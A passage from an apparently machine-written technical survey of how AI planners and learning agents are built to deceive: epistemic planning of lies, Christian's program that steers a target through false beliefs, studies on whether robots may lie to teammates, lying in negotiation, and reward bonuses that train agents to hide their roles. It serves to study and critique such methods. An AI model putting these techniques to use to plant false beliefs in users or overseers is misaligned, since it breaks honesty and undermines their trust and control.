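- Arrows for different agents connect each cell to its neighbours, much as Anne's and Bill's arrows connect the worlds in the consecutive numbers riddle.
- Each action stands for one step of the machine. Its preconditions use belief operators to check the neighbouring cells, and product update adds a world when the machine needs more tape.
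- The goal formula is true when the machine has stopped.

The task has a solution exactly when the machine stops. A program that could decide whether any given planning task has a solution could therefore decide whether any given machine stops, which Turing showed is impossible. Aucher and Bolander (2013), in *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning*, proved that the problem is undecidable with just two agents, even if no action changes any fact.

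A breadth-first search with enough time and memory will find a sequence of actions that deceives Ben if one exists. If none exists, the search may run forever, and Anna may never know whether to keep waiting or give up.

### Restrictions that make the problem decidable

Logicians have looked for restricted kinds of planning task for which a program can always determine whether a plan exists. Bolander, Charrier and colleagues surveyed the results in *DEL-based Epistemic Planning: Decidability and Complexity* (2020). Several of the restrictions rule out lies that create false beliefs.

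The simplest restriction is to have only one agent. If Ben is alone and his beliefs obey KD45, the facts and the set of possibilities he considers determine the whole epistemic state. With one coin, there are two possible facts and three sets of possibilities (heads, tails, or both), which makes six states. A planner can search all six, which guarantees a correct answer. The outside voice that tells Ben "heads" fits this restriction, but Anna doesn't because she has beliefs of her own.

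Another restriction limits what an action's preconditions may mention. Charrier, Maubert and Schwarzentruber (2016), in *On the Impact of Modal Depth in Epistemic Planning*, studied actions that change no facts. If every precondition is about plain facts, the planning problem is PSPACE-complete, like classical planning. If preconditions may contain beliefs about beliefs, the problem is undecidable again. The outside voice's lie has the precondition ¬h, a plain fact, so it falls in the decidable case. Anna's statement is a lie because of what she believes, so its precondition is B_a ¬h, which preconditions about plain facts cannot express directly.

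In *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning*, Burigana, Felli and colleagues (2023) added an axiom to the logic without changing the actions. Under this axiom, if Anna knows that Ben knows something, then Ben knows that Anna knows it. This stops differences from accumulating at ever higher orders and makes planning decidable. However, they added the axiom to S5, so the result does not apply to goals such as ¬h ∧ B_b h.

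A designer can also set a maximum plan length, which makes the search finite, though it may still take far too long. Setting a maximum order of belief instead lets the planner work without epistemic states.

### Turning beliefs into ordinary facts

*Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning* (Muise, Belle and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner called RP-MEP, which extends a method that Muise and colleagues published in 2015. RP-MEP translates the task into a classical planning task and gives that to an ordinary classical planner. The translation treats each statement about beliefs as a separate proposition, so "Ben believes heads" is either true or false, like "the box is open".

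The translation keeps the list of propositions finite by setting a maximum order of belief and not allowing "or" within a belief. Each permitted statement is a chain of phrases such as "Ben believes that" or "Ben considers it possible that", ending in a plain fact or its negation.

A classical planner does not know that these propositions are connected, so the translation has to build the logic into the actions. Suppose an action makes Ben believe heads. The translation gives it four effects:

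- "Ben believes heads" becomes true;
- "Ben does not believe heads" becomes false;
- "Ben does not believe tails" becomes true, because his beliefs must be consistent;
- "Ben believes tails" becomes false.

The designer can also state who is aware of an action, such as everyone in the room. The translation then adds effects for those agents' beliefs about the change and their beliefs about each other's beliefs, up to the maximum order.

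The list of propositions grows quickly as the order of belief rises. Each phrase in a chain names one of n agents and uses either "believes" or "considers possible", so there are (2n)ᵏ chains of k phrases, and each can end in two ways. For Anna, Ben and one coin, this gives 2 + 8 + 32 = 42 propositions up to second order, and third order adds 128 more. In Corridor, a task set in a row of rooms, Muise and colleagues let five agents have beliefs up to fifth order about one secret. The translation took about half an hour and produced 222,262 propositions, and the classical planner ran out of memory. They add that most of the interesting uses they have found need only first- or second-order beliefs.

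One of their Grapevine tasks shows a use for a lie that the coin room does not. It has four agents, three of whom can be Anna, Ben and Carl, and they all start in the same room. Anna has a secret. The goal is for Carl to believe the secret while Ben believes that Carl believes it is false. Everyone sees who moves where, but only the people in a room hear what someone says there. Agents keep the first opinion they form about a secret. The available actions include "share", which states a secret, and "fib", which denies it. Four steps are enough:

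1. Ben goes to another room.
2. Anna shares the secret, and Carl believes her.
3. Ben comes back.
4. Anna denies the secret in front of both.

Carl keeps his opinion and doesn't believe Anna's denial, because he knows better. Ben did not hear the secret, so he thinks Carl has no opinion yet and will accept what Anna says. Ben therefore wrongly believes that Carl has been fooled.

RP-MEP solved this task in 9 seconds, with a plan of four actions after a technical opening step. The plan can include Ben leaving because RP-MEP, although it plans from one agent's point of view, assumes that this agent controls what everybody does. A real Anna could not simply make Ben walk out and return; she would need to give him a reason or wait until he left on his own.

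Muise and colleagues compared RP-MEP with EFP2.0 on six Grapevine tasks with four agents, allowing up to an hour for each. EFP2.0 took 48 seconds for the task with Ben and Carl. With first-order beliefs and a four-part goal, RP-MEP took about half a second and EFP2.0 took 45 minutes. With second-order beliefs and an eight-part goal, RP-MEP found a 27-action plan in 10 seconds, while EFP2.0 ran out of time. Removing facts irrelevant to the goal cut EFP2.0's 45 minutes to 100 seconds, so some of the difference is unrelated to how the planners represent beliefs.

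The ban on "or" is a bigger problem for deception than one would expect from these results. In the coin room, Ben trusts Anna because he believes that she either believes heads or believes tails, B_b(B_a h ∨ B_a ¬h). RP-MEP cannot store this belief. Muise and colleagues illustrate the problem with a secret in an envelope. If Bob reads the secret and then watches Alice read it, RP-MEP correctly derives that Bob believes Alice believes it. If Alice reads it first, Bob should remember that she knows what the secret is, and work out what she believes once he has read it himself. RP-MEP cannot store the first of these beliefs, so it never derives the second. It therefore cannot derive a hearer's trust from what the hearer thinks the speaker has seen, and the designer has to specify in each announcement who will believe it.

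### Which planner was the first to produce lies

RP-MEP found a plan containing a lie two years before EFP3.0 appeared. It solved the Grapevine task with Ben and Carl, where every solution must contain a lie because "fib" is the only action that can make anybody believe that a secret is false. EFP2.0 solved the same task in a comparison with RP-MEP. Muise and colleagues explain that EFP2.0 can handle an untruthful announcement as long as it does not have to overturn what a listener already believes. Pham and colleagues, however, knew of no planner before EFP3.0 that could put lies in its plans. They cite the 2021 paper on RP-MEP but count RP-MEP among the systems that cannot handle lies.

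In 2021, *Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs, Trust and Lies* had already added lies to a planner of the EFP family. Two of its five authors, Pontelli and Son, also wrote the EFP3.0 paper, which does not cite it. In his doctoral thesis *Planning while Believing to Know*, which covers the same work, Fabiano names RP-MEP as the only other planner he knows of that can handle such tasks. The 2021 paper provides weaker evidence, because the worked example in its supplement shows how one lie, applied to a given state, changes five agents' beliefs, but does not show a search that arrives at a lie.

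EFP3.0 combines features that earlier planners lacked, though it was not the first to produce a lie. RP-MEP sets a maximum order of belief and cannot represent beliefs that contain "or". The 2021 EFP planner reads each hearer's attitude to the speaker from a table in the input. EFP3.0 determines whether an announcement is a lie, has no maximum order of belief, and makes the hearer's response depend on what the hearer already believes about the statement and the speaker.

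### Rebuilding beliefs from what each agent last saw

The planner in *Planning with Multi-agent Belief using Justified Perspectives* (Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, 2023) keeps a history of ordinary states and a rule for what each agent can see in each of them, instead of storing beliefs. To work out what Ben believes about the coin, it goes back to the last state in which he saw it, on the principle that people go on believing what they have seen until they see otherwise.

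The secret move from the coin room shows how this produces a false belief.

| Moment | Coin | Ben sees the coin | Ben's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| both look | heads | yes | heads |
| Ben leaves | heads | no | heads |
| Anna turns the coin | tails | no | heads |

For a second-order belief, the planner applies the rule twice. To find what Anna believes Ben believes, it reconstructs the history as Anna saw it, then determines what Ben could see in that version. It does this only when a precondition or goal mentions the belief, so it avoids both the growing epistemic states of EFP3.0 and the long list of propositions in RP-MEP. In Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky's experiments, it solved existing benchmarks more efficiently than the planner they compared it with.

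This method suits hidden actions better than lies. Under the basic rule, Ben's belief about the coin depends only on the coin and on when he could see it, so nothing Anna says can change it. To model lies, a designer would have to add rules for what a hearer comes to believe from a statement and for what happens when a statement conflicts with something he has seen. Because the basic rule relies on the last sighting, an agent who has never seen the coin also has no belief about it, even if he could have worked out the answer from other evidence.

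### Learning which states to try first

A planner can save computation by searching fewer epistemic states instead of simplifying how it represents them. Briglia and colleagues trained a graph neural network, a machine-learning model for data made of points and connections, to estimate how many actions separate an epistemic state from the nearest goal. The worlds and arrows in an epistemic state already form a graph, so the network can take the state as input, along with a description of the goal.

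To produce training data, their planner explored practice tasks up to a fixed depth. Whenever it reached a goal, it worked backwards and labelled each state on the way with its distance from the nearest goal. One task can yield thousands of labelled states. When the planner faces a new task, it adds the network's estimate for each state to the number of actions already taken and tries the state with the lowest total first. The planner solved 75 of 79 tasks this way, but only 49 when it used the network's estimate alone.

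Briglia and colleagues then compared this planner with breadth-first search on 66 new tasks, with a ten-minute limit per task. On the tasks that both solved, the learned heuristic reduced the typical number of states examined from 242 to 64. The typical time stayed at about one second, because the network takes longer to evaluate each state than breadth-first search takes to process it. The researchers expect to save some of this time by evaluating many states at once. Of the 66 tasks, the learned heuristic solved 59 and breadth-first search solved 61. In another comparison on 75 tasks, a network trained on only two sets of tasks solved 64, while four hand-built heuristics each solved between 37 and 62.

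The learned heuristic did worst in Grapevine, where it solved eight of twelve tasks and breadth-first search solved ten. Briglia and colleagues explain that few action sequences reach the goal there, and that states which look alike can need very different plans. They used the standard version of Grapevine, but lies are likely to make this problem worse. With a skeptical hearer, whether Anna's lie works can depend on one arrow to a world where the coin is heads up, and two states that differ only in that arrow are almost identical inputs to the network.

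## How a false belief is used to steer what the target does

Most of the plans so far end when Ben believes that the coin lies heads up. A deceiver usually wants the target to hold such a belief because of what it will lead the target to do. Suppose the coin lies tails up, Ben can bet a euro on either side, and Anna will take the other side of his bet. Her goal changes from ¬h ∧ B_b h to "Ben has bet on heads", and his false belief becomes only a means to that goal.

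Product update predicts that Ben will believe heads after Anna's lie, but not that he will bet on heads. His bet depends on what he wants and what else he can do. If he wants to win, he will bet on heads. If he wants to lose because Anna needs the euro, the same false belief will make him bet on tails, and he will win. If he can open the box first, he may look. Anna also has more falsehoods to choose from than before. She could say nothing about which side is up and instead convince him that heads pays ten times as much as tails.

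RP-MEP assumes that the planning agent controls everyone, so it does not have to predict what Ben will choose. To steer Ben when he acts for himself, Anna must work out which plan he would make from each set of beliefs she could give him. Ward and Hexmoor similarly measure the power of a message by the damage the hearer suffers from revising his beliefs and plans in response, so a false belief that leaves his plan unchanged has no power.

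### Planning on the target's behalf

*Strategic Deception in Agents* (Christian, 2004), a master's thesis supervised by R. Michael Young, presents a program that predicts how a false belief will affect what the target does. In the opening example, Danielle's car has broken down and she is walking to a gas station to phone for help. A serial killer who wants her inside his house tells her that the gas station's phone is out of order and offers her the one in his house. If she believes him, she will go there to make her call.

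The program produces a list of statements, some true and some false, for the deceiver to make. It needs the following inputs:

- the actual state of the world, and the deceiver's goals;
- the target's goals, and the actions available to her;
- the facts she is certain of, about which she accepts no lies;
- the facts she believes but will give up if the deceiver contradicts them;
- her way of ranking plans, which in the thesis is always by length, with shorter plans better;
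- observation rules, which specify what she will see in which circumstances.

The target is a skeptical hearer about some facts and a revising hearer about others. Where she has no opinion, she believes whatever the deceiver says. Her initial beliefs are all true, so every false belief in her plan comes from the deceiver. Christian assumes that someone has already worked out which lies she would believe.

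The program first looks for a *candidate plan*, one that the target thinks will achieve her goals and that achieves the deceiver's goals along the way. Every action in it must serve her own goals, because she does not know the deceiver's. The deceiver's goals must all be true at the same moment, if only briefly. Her plan may fail after that moment, so it can depend on, for example, a phone that does not work.

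To find candidate plans, Christian adapted an existing planner called LPG. LPG repeatedly adds an action to an unfinished plan or removes one, favoring the changes it estimates will leave the least work. Christian extended this estimate to include the number of actions still needed to bring in the deceiver's goals and the number needed to keep the target from noticing a lie. When an action requires something that is not true, the program can add a lie to the plan to meet that requirement.

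The target follows her plan step by step. She stops as soon as she sees that the deceiver said something false, or finds that she cannot carry out the next action. A lie must therefore stay undiscovered until the deceiver's goals are achieved. The program uses the observation rules to determine what would reveal each lie, and it rejects plans that would reveal one before then. A lie can stay hidden for different reasons at different times. For example, a deceiver could keep someone from seeing inside a box by first keeping her out of the room and later closing the box.

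The target may still prefer a different plan, so the program runs an ordinary planner on what she will believe after hearing the statements. If this produces a *competing plan*, one that is at least as short but does not achieve the deceiver's goals, the program looks for a fact that the plan relies on and that the deceiver can safely deny.

In Danielle's case, the result is three statements: there is a phone in the house (true), it works (false), and the one at the gas station does not (false). The first lie makes going to the house look like a solution, and the second rules out the gas station.

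### The key and the trap room

Christian works through one example in full, in which Anna is the deceiver and Ben is the target. It takes place in a building with five rooms: a hall, a key room, a side room, a trap room and a goal room. The only doors connect the hall to the key room, the key room to both the side room and the trap room, and the side room to the goal room.

Ben is in the hall and wants to take the key to the goal room. Anna wants him in the trap room, holding the key. He has a correct idea of where the doors are but will believe what Anna tells him about any door he cannot see. He does not know where the key is. When he enters a room, he sees everything in it, including the doors.

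The candidate plan has four actions:

1. Go to the key room.
2. Take the key.
3. Go to the trap room.
4. Go to the goal room.

The last action requires a door between the trap room and the goal room, so Anna has to say that there is one. Ben won't see that it is missing until he enters the trap room, which is where Anna wants him.

A competing plan goes through the side room instead. It also takes four actions, but unlike the candidate plan, it would work. It relies on three doors. Ben can already see the door between the hall and the key room. He will see the door between the key room and the side room when he fetches the key, so a lie about it would fail before he reached the trap room. He can see the door between the side room and the goal room only from one of those two rooms, so it is the only door Anna can safely lie about.

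She therefore tells Ben truthfully that the key is in the key room, but falsely that a door leads from the trap room to the goal room and that no door leads from the side room to the goal room.

In the run that Christian prints, the program found the candidate plan and then the competing plan, added the second lie, and looked for further competing plans until it reached its search limit. Reaching the limit does not prove that no further competing plan exists, but in this building that is easy to check by hand, since Ben still believes in only one way into the goal room, and it leads through the trap room.

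The printed output also shows a weakness in the model of Ben. The program treats each direction of a door as a separate fact, so after Anna's second lie, Ben believes he cannot go from the side room to the goal room but still believes he can go the other way. A real person would probably find this odd and ask about it. Christian suggests adding rules that let the target make inferences, such as that a door blocked in one direction is also blocked in the other.

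### When the target does something else

Small changes to the example can defeat Anna's plan. If Ben is certain that the side room leads to the goal room, Anna can no longer convince him that there is no door between them. If she told any other lie to block the competing plan, he would discover it too early. He then has two plans of equal length, and she cannot count on him to choose the one she wants. Christian points out that deception becomes harder as the target knows more, and impossible once the target knows enough.

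Suppose instead that Ben can see into the trap room from the key room. He notices that there is no second door before he has any reason to go in. Anna cannot avoid this by sending him another way, because he has to fetch the key.

Anna may also be wrong about what Ben wants. If he only wants the key, he will pick it up in the key room and stop there, whatever he believes about the other doors. If he wants to reach the goal room but prefers familiar routes to short ones, he may ignore her advice. Danielle might likewise prefer a long walk to entering a stranger's house, and a program that ranks plans only by length would miss this.

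The program can also fail when its model of the target is correct. Christian assumes that the target always finds the shortest plan, but the program uses a faster search that may not find it. Ben might therefore think of a shorter route that the program's search missed.

Christian reports no experiments, explaining that there is no ready group of targets to test the program on, that standard planning problems would need a lot of adaptation, and that a plan that works on a modelled target might not convince a person. The thesis proposes comparing the program's lies with those people invent for the same situation, and asking people whether the lies would work. It concludes that the program succeeds in "a significant number of cases", but gives no count. The printed run shows that the method can work in a small building with a target that behaves exactly as the model predicts.

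### Lies as changes to someone's model of a task

Christian's program can lie only about the facts at the start. A deceiver could also change the target's beliefs about which actions are possible and what they do. Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019), start from honest explanation to study such lies.

Suppose a rescue worker takes a detour through a damaged building. The detour makes no sense to her teammate, whose old map shows a much shorter route as open. To explain it, she changes his model of the task until her plan is the best one in both their models. In an honest explanation, every change must agree with her own model.

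A liar doesn't have to keep her explanation true, so she may make any change to the listener's beliefs that has the desired effect. Since the honest changes are still among her options, her shortest explanation is never longer than the shortest honest one, and it may be shorter. In this case, several heaps of rubble block the direct route, and the worker would have to mention all of them to justify her detour honestly. She could instead falsely say that a certain door is blocked, which alone would explain the whole detour.

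Unlike Anna, who lied to change Ben's plan, the worker lies to make her own plan look reasonable. Her lie may also affect what her teammate does, because he could later avoid a door he needs.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whether they approved of this lie and of two other ways to manipulate a teammate. In the first, a rescuer falsely reports that an area has already been searched so that their teammate will go elsewhere. In the second, a rescuer without a key says nothing but blocks their teammate's path, so that the teammate has to unlock a door that both can then use.

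One group of 49 participants judged how a human should treat a human teammate, a second group of 50 judged a robot's behavior towards a human, and a third group of 48 imagined that they had a robot teammate themselves. All of them rated their agreement on a five-point scale, first in general and then assuming the teammate would probably find out.

Many participants approved of the false search report and many opposed it. Neither the type of teammate nor the chance of being found out made much difference. Participants were more accepting of the false explanation, and about 60% approved of it when the teammate was a robot. When the teammate was likely to find out, only the group with the robot teammate still approved. Participants were ambivalent about one human blocking another's path, but about 60% approved of blocking a robot's. Support for blocking also fell when discovery was likely.

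Overall, participants gave almost identical answers about a human misleading a human and a robot misleading a human. They seemed to care more about who was misled than about who did the misleading.

The study measures approval of lies that work, because each question states that the behavior achieves its purpose. No one in the study actually lied or was deceived. The question about the blocked path is also badly worded, since it asks whether it is fine to give "untrue information" although the rescuer gives none.

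Christian's program ignores what happens after the target discovers the deception. The killer needs Danielle to believe him only until she is in the house, but teammates have to go on working together. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a textbook on planning around people's expectations, describes white lies as a way to improve a team's results, but notes that most existing methods deal with a single task. In a longer relationship, a planner would also have to predict how each action affects the other person's trust.

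### Steering through beliefs about goals

Ben could also wonder why Anna is telling him about the doors. *An Agent Framework for Manipulation Games* (Torres, 2021) proposes agents that reason this way. They have beliefs about each other's beliefs, infer each other's goals from what they say and do, and plan statements the same way they plan physical actions. The effect of a statement then depends partly on what the hearer thinks the speaker is trying to achieve.

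Torres illustrates this with three army officers. Aisha has hidden a magical object in the common room of Bo Yang's squad, and she can recover it unseen only if the squad leaves. Chinira commands both Aisha and Bo Yang. Bo Yang despises Chinira and thinks she cares only about promoting herself.

1. Aisha tells Chinira that an approaching enemy squad has a spirit with it, which a ritual from a certain book can defeat. She does not mention that the report comes from Deepak, who is unreliable.
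2. Chinira trusts Aisha. She decides to fetch the book herself and sends Aisha to tell Bo Yang to stay in the garrison.
3. Aisha delivers the order. She tells Bo Yang that the story of the spirit comes from Deepak, but not how Chinira came to her decision.
4. Bo Yang doubts that there is a spirit and concludes that Chinira wants the glory for herself. He leads his soldiers out to fight, and their room is empty for several days.

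Aisha can predict that Bo Yang will leave, because she knows what he believes about Chinira's goals and so how he will interpret the order. A planner that considered only his orders would predict that he would stay. Everything Aisha tells him is true, but he leaves because of a false belief about why Chinira gave the order.

Torres's agents also remember the source of each belief. If Bo Yang later found that Aisha was unreliable, he could give up the beliefs he had accepted from her. The epistemic states in earlier sections don't include sources.

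Such planning would take a lot of computation, because for each statement she considers, Aisha has to work out what the hearer will infer about her goals and then what he will do. She may also be wrong about his goals. If Bo Yang had respected Chinira, for example, he would have obeyed the order. Torres names existing algorithms for each part of the process but has not combined them in a working program, so the story illustrates the idea but doesn't test it.

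### Lying about one's own goals

An agent can gain in a negotiation by giving the other side a false belief about what the agent wants. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989), in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, considered agents that hide some of their tasks from each other. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1991), in *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, showed that agents that have to rearrange blocks can benefit from some lies. A later paper, *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, gives the arithmetic behind such lies.

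Let Anna and Ben be the two agents. Anna wants the black block on top of a gray block in slot 2. Ben wants the white block on top of a gray block in slot 1. Picking up a block counts as one operation, and so does putting it down. Either agent would need eight operations to reach their goal alone. Together they can reach both goals with eight operations in total, if one does two and the other does six.

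Each agent's gain is the amount of work it would do to reach the goal alone minus the amount it does under a deal. Neither accepts a loss, and they choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who does which share.

Anna falsely says that she will accept any block under the black one. She could achieve this goal alone with two operations, so Ben cannot expect her to do more than two. He agrees to do the other six operations.

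| | Anna's operations | Ben's operations | Anna's real gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 4 on average | 4 on average | 4 | 4 |
| Anna lies | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Anna still gets a gray block under the black one, because the only arrangement that satisfies both Ben's goal and the goal she claims to have is the one she wants. She has to know Ben's goal to rely on this. If he did not need the white block in slot 1, the black block might end up on top of the white one because he believed her lie, which would satisfy the goal she claimed but not her real one.

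An agent can gain by lying even when the agents cannot both get what they want. In one example, Anna and Ben want the same block in different places, but both want another pair of blocks swapped. If they are honest, they swap the pair together and toss a coin to decide where the disputed block goes, and each gains 2 on average. If Anna pretends not to care much about the swap, the odds shift in her favor. Her average gain rises to 2 4/7, and Ben's falls to 1 3/7.

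Ben cannot detect Anna's lie about the gray block from the result, because the final arrangement is consistent with what she said. He could detect it if he already knew her goal, or if she objected to a plan that gave her exactly what she asked for. An invented task is easier to expose. If Anna claims to have a letter to deliver and the agreement assigns it to Ben, she must either produce a letter or admit there is none.

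Whether an agent gains by lying also depends on the type of work. Ben's actions helped Anna because moving blocks for his own goal also achieved hers. Delivering letters has no such side effects, so an agent who hides a letter has to deliver it alone. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, its application to task oriented domains*, proved that no lie benefits the liar if two conditions hold. A lottery must assign all the work to one agent, and an extra task must never add more work to a larger set of tasks than to a smaller set contained in it. If the second condition is weakened to require only that combining two sets of tasks takes no more work than doing them separately, inventing a task often benefits the liar, even one who does not fully know the other agent's goals.

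Later researchers allowed for more complicated negotiators. Sakama, Son and Pontelli (2011), in *A Logical Formulation for Negotiation among Dishonest Agents*, add deliberately false information to the agents' knowledge bases for the agents to use in bargaining. Gratch, Nazari and Johnson study how to gain the most from lying to people. Because people also judge whether a deal is fair, the liar has to keep up an appearance of fairness.

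A designer can choose negotiation rules that make honesty the best strategy, rather than try to catch liars. For tasks like the one with the blocks, Zlotkin and Rosenschein found such rules for agents who know each other's goals but not how much each agent values them. They could not find any for agents whose goals are private.

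## How deep and how certain the deceiver's model of the target must be

The designer of Christian's program supplies its model of the target, but a deceiver usually has to guess what the target believes and wants. The deceiver must also decide how deeply to model the target's thoughts about other people's thoughts.

### How many orders of belief

Anna needs only first-order theory of mind to turn the coin over in secret, but she needs second-order theory of mind to lie, because Ben's trust depends on what he thinks she knows. If Ben distrusts her, telling him the truth so that he believes the opposite also takes second-order theory of mind, because it relies on him believing that she doesn't mean what she says. If Ben wonders whether Anna knows about his distrust, she needs third-order theory of mind.

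*Lie to Me* (Dias, Reis and Paiva, 2013) compared one order of theory of mind with two in a variant of the party game Werewolf, also known as Mafia. One of the five computer-controlled players is the werewolf, and the other four are victims. The victims try to identify the werewolf, while it tries to eliminate them and stay hidden until they no longer outnumber it.

Each agent models another by running a simplified copy of its own program with that agent's beliefs. When something happens, the agent works out who could have noticed and updates only its copies of those agents. A copy can contain further copies, so an agent can model what one agent thinks another thinks. The planner can then use a condition such as A:B:Suspects(A), which is true when the planning agent thinks that A thinks that B suspects A, and can also make such a condition a goal.

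Both versions of the werewolf know the rules victims use to decide whom to suspect, so both can calculate whom each victim suspects. The first-order werewolf eliminates victims who suspect it, and tries to make a victim suspect another victim whom nobody has accused yet. The second-order werewolf can also calculate what the victims think about other players' suspicions, including the werewolf's. It avoids drawing attention and tries to make the victims believe that it thinks the way they do.

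Dias and colleagues ran each version ten times. The first-order werewolf lost every game before reaching the last round. The second-order werewolf won two games and lasted 0.6 turns longer on average.

Ten runs are too few to show that the second order helped. A werewolf that wins one game in five will still lose ten in a row about one time in nine. If two equally good versions play ten games each and win two in total, the same version gets both wins almost half the time. Dias and colleagues don't report how much the number of turns varied, so the difference of 0.6 could also be due to chance. Even more runs wouldn't isolate the effect of depth, because the two werewolves also differ in strategy. Lying low may simply be a better strategy, and a first-order werewolf could follow a crude version of it by copying the victims' accusations.

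A deceiver may gain little from theory of mind beyond the second order. In simulations by de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), agents with first- and second-order theory of mind beat opponents with shallower models, but further orders had limited benefit. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) therefore limit the deceivers in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* to two orders.

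### Lying with an uncertain model of the target

*Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) describes a deceiver who is unsure what the target believes and whether the target trusts her. The paper's example fits the coin room. The coin is tails up, and Ben asks Anna whether it is heads up. He believes that a bet on heads will win if the coin is heads up, and Anna wants him to conclude that the bet will win. She chooses her answer as follows.

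1. She supposes that she gives a certain answer and that Ben believes it.
2. She adds the answer to what she thinks he already believes, and works out what he would conclude.
3. If he would reach the conclusion she wants, she estimates the chance of success.
4. If the estimate reaches her threshold, she gives that answer. If no answer passes, she gives one that does not lead to the conclusion she wants, which in this case is the truth.

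The estimate is a product of three numbers between 0 and 1:

> estimated success = trust × skill × confidence

Trust is how far Ben trusts what Anna tells him, skill is how well she can read his trust, and confidence is how sure she is of her model of his beliefs. A cautious deceiver lies only if the product of the three is at least 0.75, and a reckless one only if it is at least 0.25. A "sceptical" hearer believes the answer if his trust is at least 0.75, and a "credulous" one if it is at least 0.25. A hearer whose trust is below his threshold believes the opposite of what he hears, as the mistrustful hearer does in Fabiano and Dovier's planner.

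In the worked example, a cautious Anna faces a sceptical Ben. Ben's trust is 0.4, and skill and confidence are both 0.8, so the estimate is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.26. This is far below Anna's threshold of 0.75, so she gives up on deceiving him and truthfully says "tails". But Ben's trust is below his threshold, so he concludes that the coin is heads up and that a bet on heads will win. Sarkadi and colleagues call this unintended deception. With the same three numbers, the other pairings turn out as follows.

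| | Sceptical Ben | Credulous Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious Anna | she says "tails", he believes heads | she says "tails", he believes tails |
| Reckless Anna | she says "heads", he believes tails | she says "heads", he believes heads |

Two of the four pairings end with the false belief Anna wanted, but she planned it in only one.

The table also shows that 0.26 is not the chance that Anna's lie will work, because at this level of trust a sceptical Ben always believes the opposite of what she says. A lie is therefore certain to fail, and the truth is certain to mislead him. In the formula, greater skill at reading Ben always makes lying more promising, but a skilled Anna who noticed his distrust would deceive him by telling the truth. Sarkadi points out in *Deception* (2018) that this can work on someone who thinks the deceiver is a liar. The 2019 model cannot plan this, because in the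 first step Anna always assumes that Ben will believe her. Sarkadi and colleagues say that such a plan would need a higher order of theory of mind than their agents have.

The cautious deceiver hardly ever lies. Even if trust, skill and confidence were all 0.9, their product would be 0.73, just short of the threshold. Sarkadi and colleagues leave the calculation of these values to other work, so the results depend entirely on numbers a designer supplies. Their evaluation lists what the rules imply for each combination of numbers and does not test the model on people.

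They implemented the model in Jason, a programming language for software agents. Jason automatically records where each belief came from, and the researchers added entries for what other agents believe. These entries distinguish believing that someone is undecided from not knowing whether he is, two states that a deceiver could easily confuse. If Anna believes that Ben is undecided, her program records in one entry that he doesn't believe heads and in another that he doesn't believe tails. If she doesn't know whether he is undecided, it contains neither entry. The rule that lets her answer his question with a lie requires both entries, so she will not use it on someone whose opinion she doesn't know.

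### Rewarding actions that mislead

Aitchison and colleagues trained their deceivers with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually comes to choose more often those that bring more reward. They added a bonus for actions that make other players less certain of the deceiver's true role, a method they call Bayesian belief manipulation.

The setting is a computer game, Rescue the General. In the main version, four blue soldiers know where a general is and must drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier must find the general and kill him. One green soldier earns points by harvesting trees. The soldiers can see only a few tiles around them and cannot talk. Only red can see which team others belong to, so the blue soldiers have to work out whom they can cooperate with from how others behave.

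The bonus depends on a ratio that the researchers write as ρ. For an action a:

> ρ = π\*(a) / Σ_z π_z(a) P(z)
>
> bonus = −log ρ

Here π\*(a) is the probability that a player with the deceiver's true role would take the action, π_z(a) is the same probability for role z, and P(z) is the observer's current probability that the deceiver has role z. By Bayes' rule, the observer's new probability for the true role is the old one multiplied by ρ. An action with ρ below 1 makes the true role seem less likely and earns the deceiver a positive bonus, while an action with ρ above 1 makes it seem more likely and reduces the deceiver's reward.

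Suppose a blue soldier watches the red soldier but cannot tell which color he is. Of the five other soldiers, one is red, one is green and three are blue, so the blue soldier starts with a 20% probability for red, 20% for green and 60% for blue. The chances of each action below are invented for illustration.

| Red's action | Chance if red | Chance if green | Chance if blue | ρ | Bonus | Blue's new probability for "red" |
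|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| harvests a tree | 10% | 50% | 10% | 0.56 | +0.59 | 11% |
| shoots | 50% | 10% | 10% | 2.78 | −1.02 | 56% |

The calculation is second-order because red has to make it from the point of view of the observer, blue, including what blue thinks red can see. A shot towards the general gives red away if blue knows that red can see the general. If red believes that blue is unaware of the general, red may expect the same shot to look harmless.

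Aitchison and colleagues trained two groups of agents, with four runs in each. In one group they gave red the bonus, which they set to make up about a quarter of red's reward. The results below are from the end of training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Red without bonus | Red with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability that blue gave to players' true roles | 0.707 ± 0.07 | 0.617 ± 0.08 |
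| Red's score | −8.71 ± 0.04 | −7.21 ± 0.58 |

Four runs per group do not establish Aitchison and colleagues' conclusion that the deceptive red agents left blue worse off than if it had observed nothing. A blue soldier that ignored everything it saw and relied only on team sizes would score 0.659 on the first measure, which lies within both confidence intervals. The improvement in red's score is statistically significant but appeared only at the end of training. Red gets −10 points for a loss, 5 for a timeout and 10 for a win, so its scores imply that it still lost more than 80% of its games with the bonus, compared with more than 90% without it.

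Without the bonus, red did not learn to hide its role. Green learned to hide its own role even though it never received a bonus. The researchers suspect that red had begun to pose as green, so green had to avoid looking green to survive blue's attacks.

Anna's goal, ¬h ∧ B_b h, requires Ben to hold one particular false belief, but the bonus only requires red to lower blue's belief in the truth. Red can earn it whichever false role blue then finds more likely, and can do so by leaving blue merely confused. Unlike EFP3.0, red doesn't search for a plan during the game. After training, the researchers discard the part of the network that predicts other players' beliefs, and red acts on the habits the bonus shaped.

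### What probabilities add to arrows

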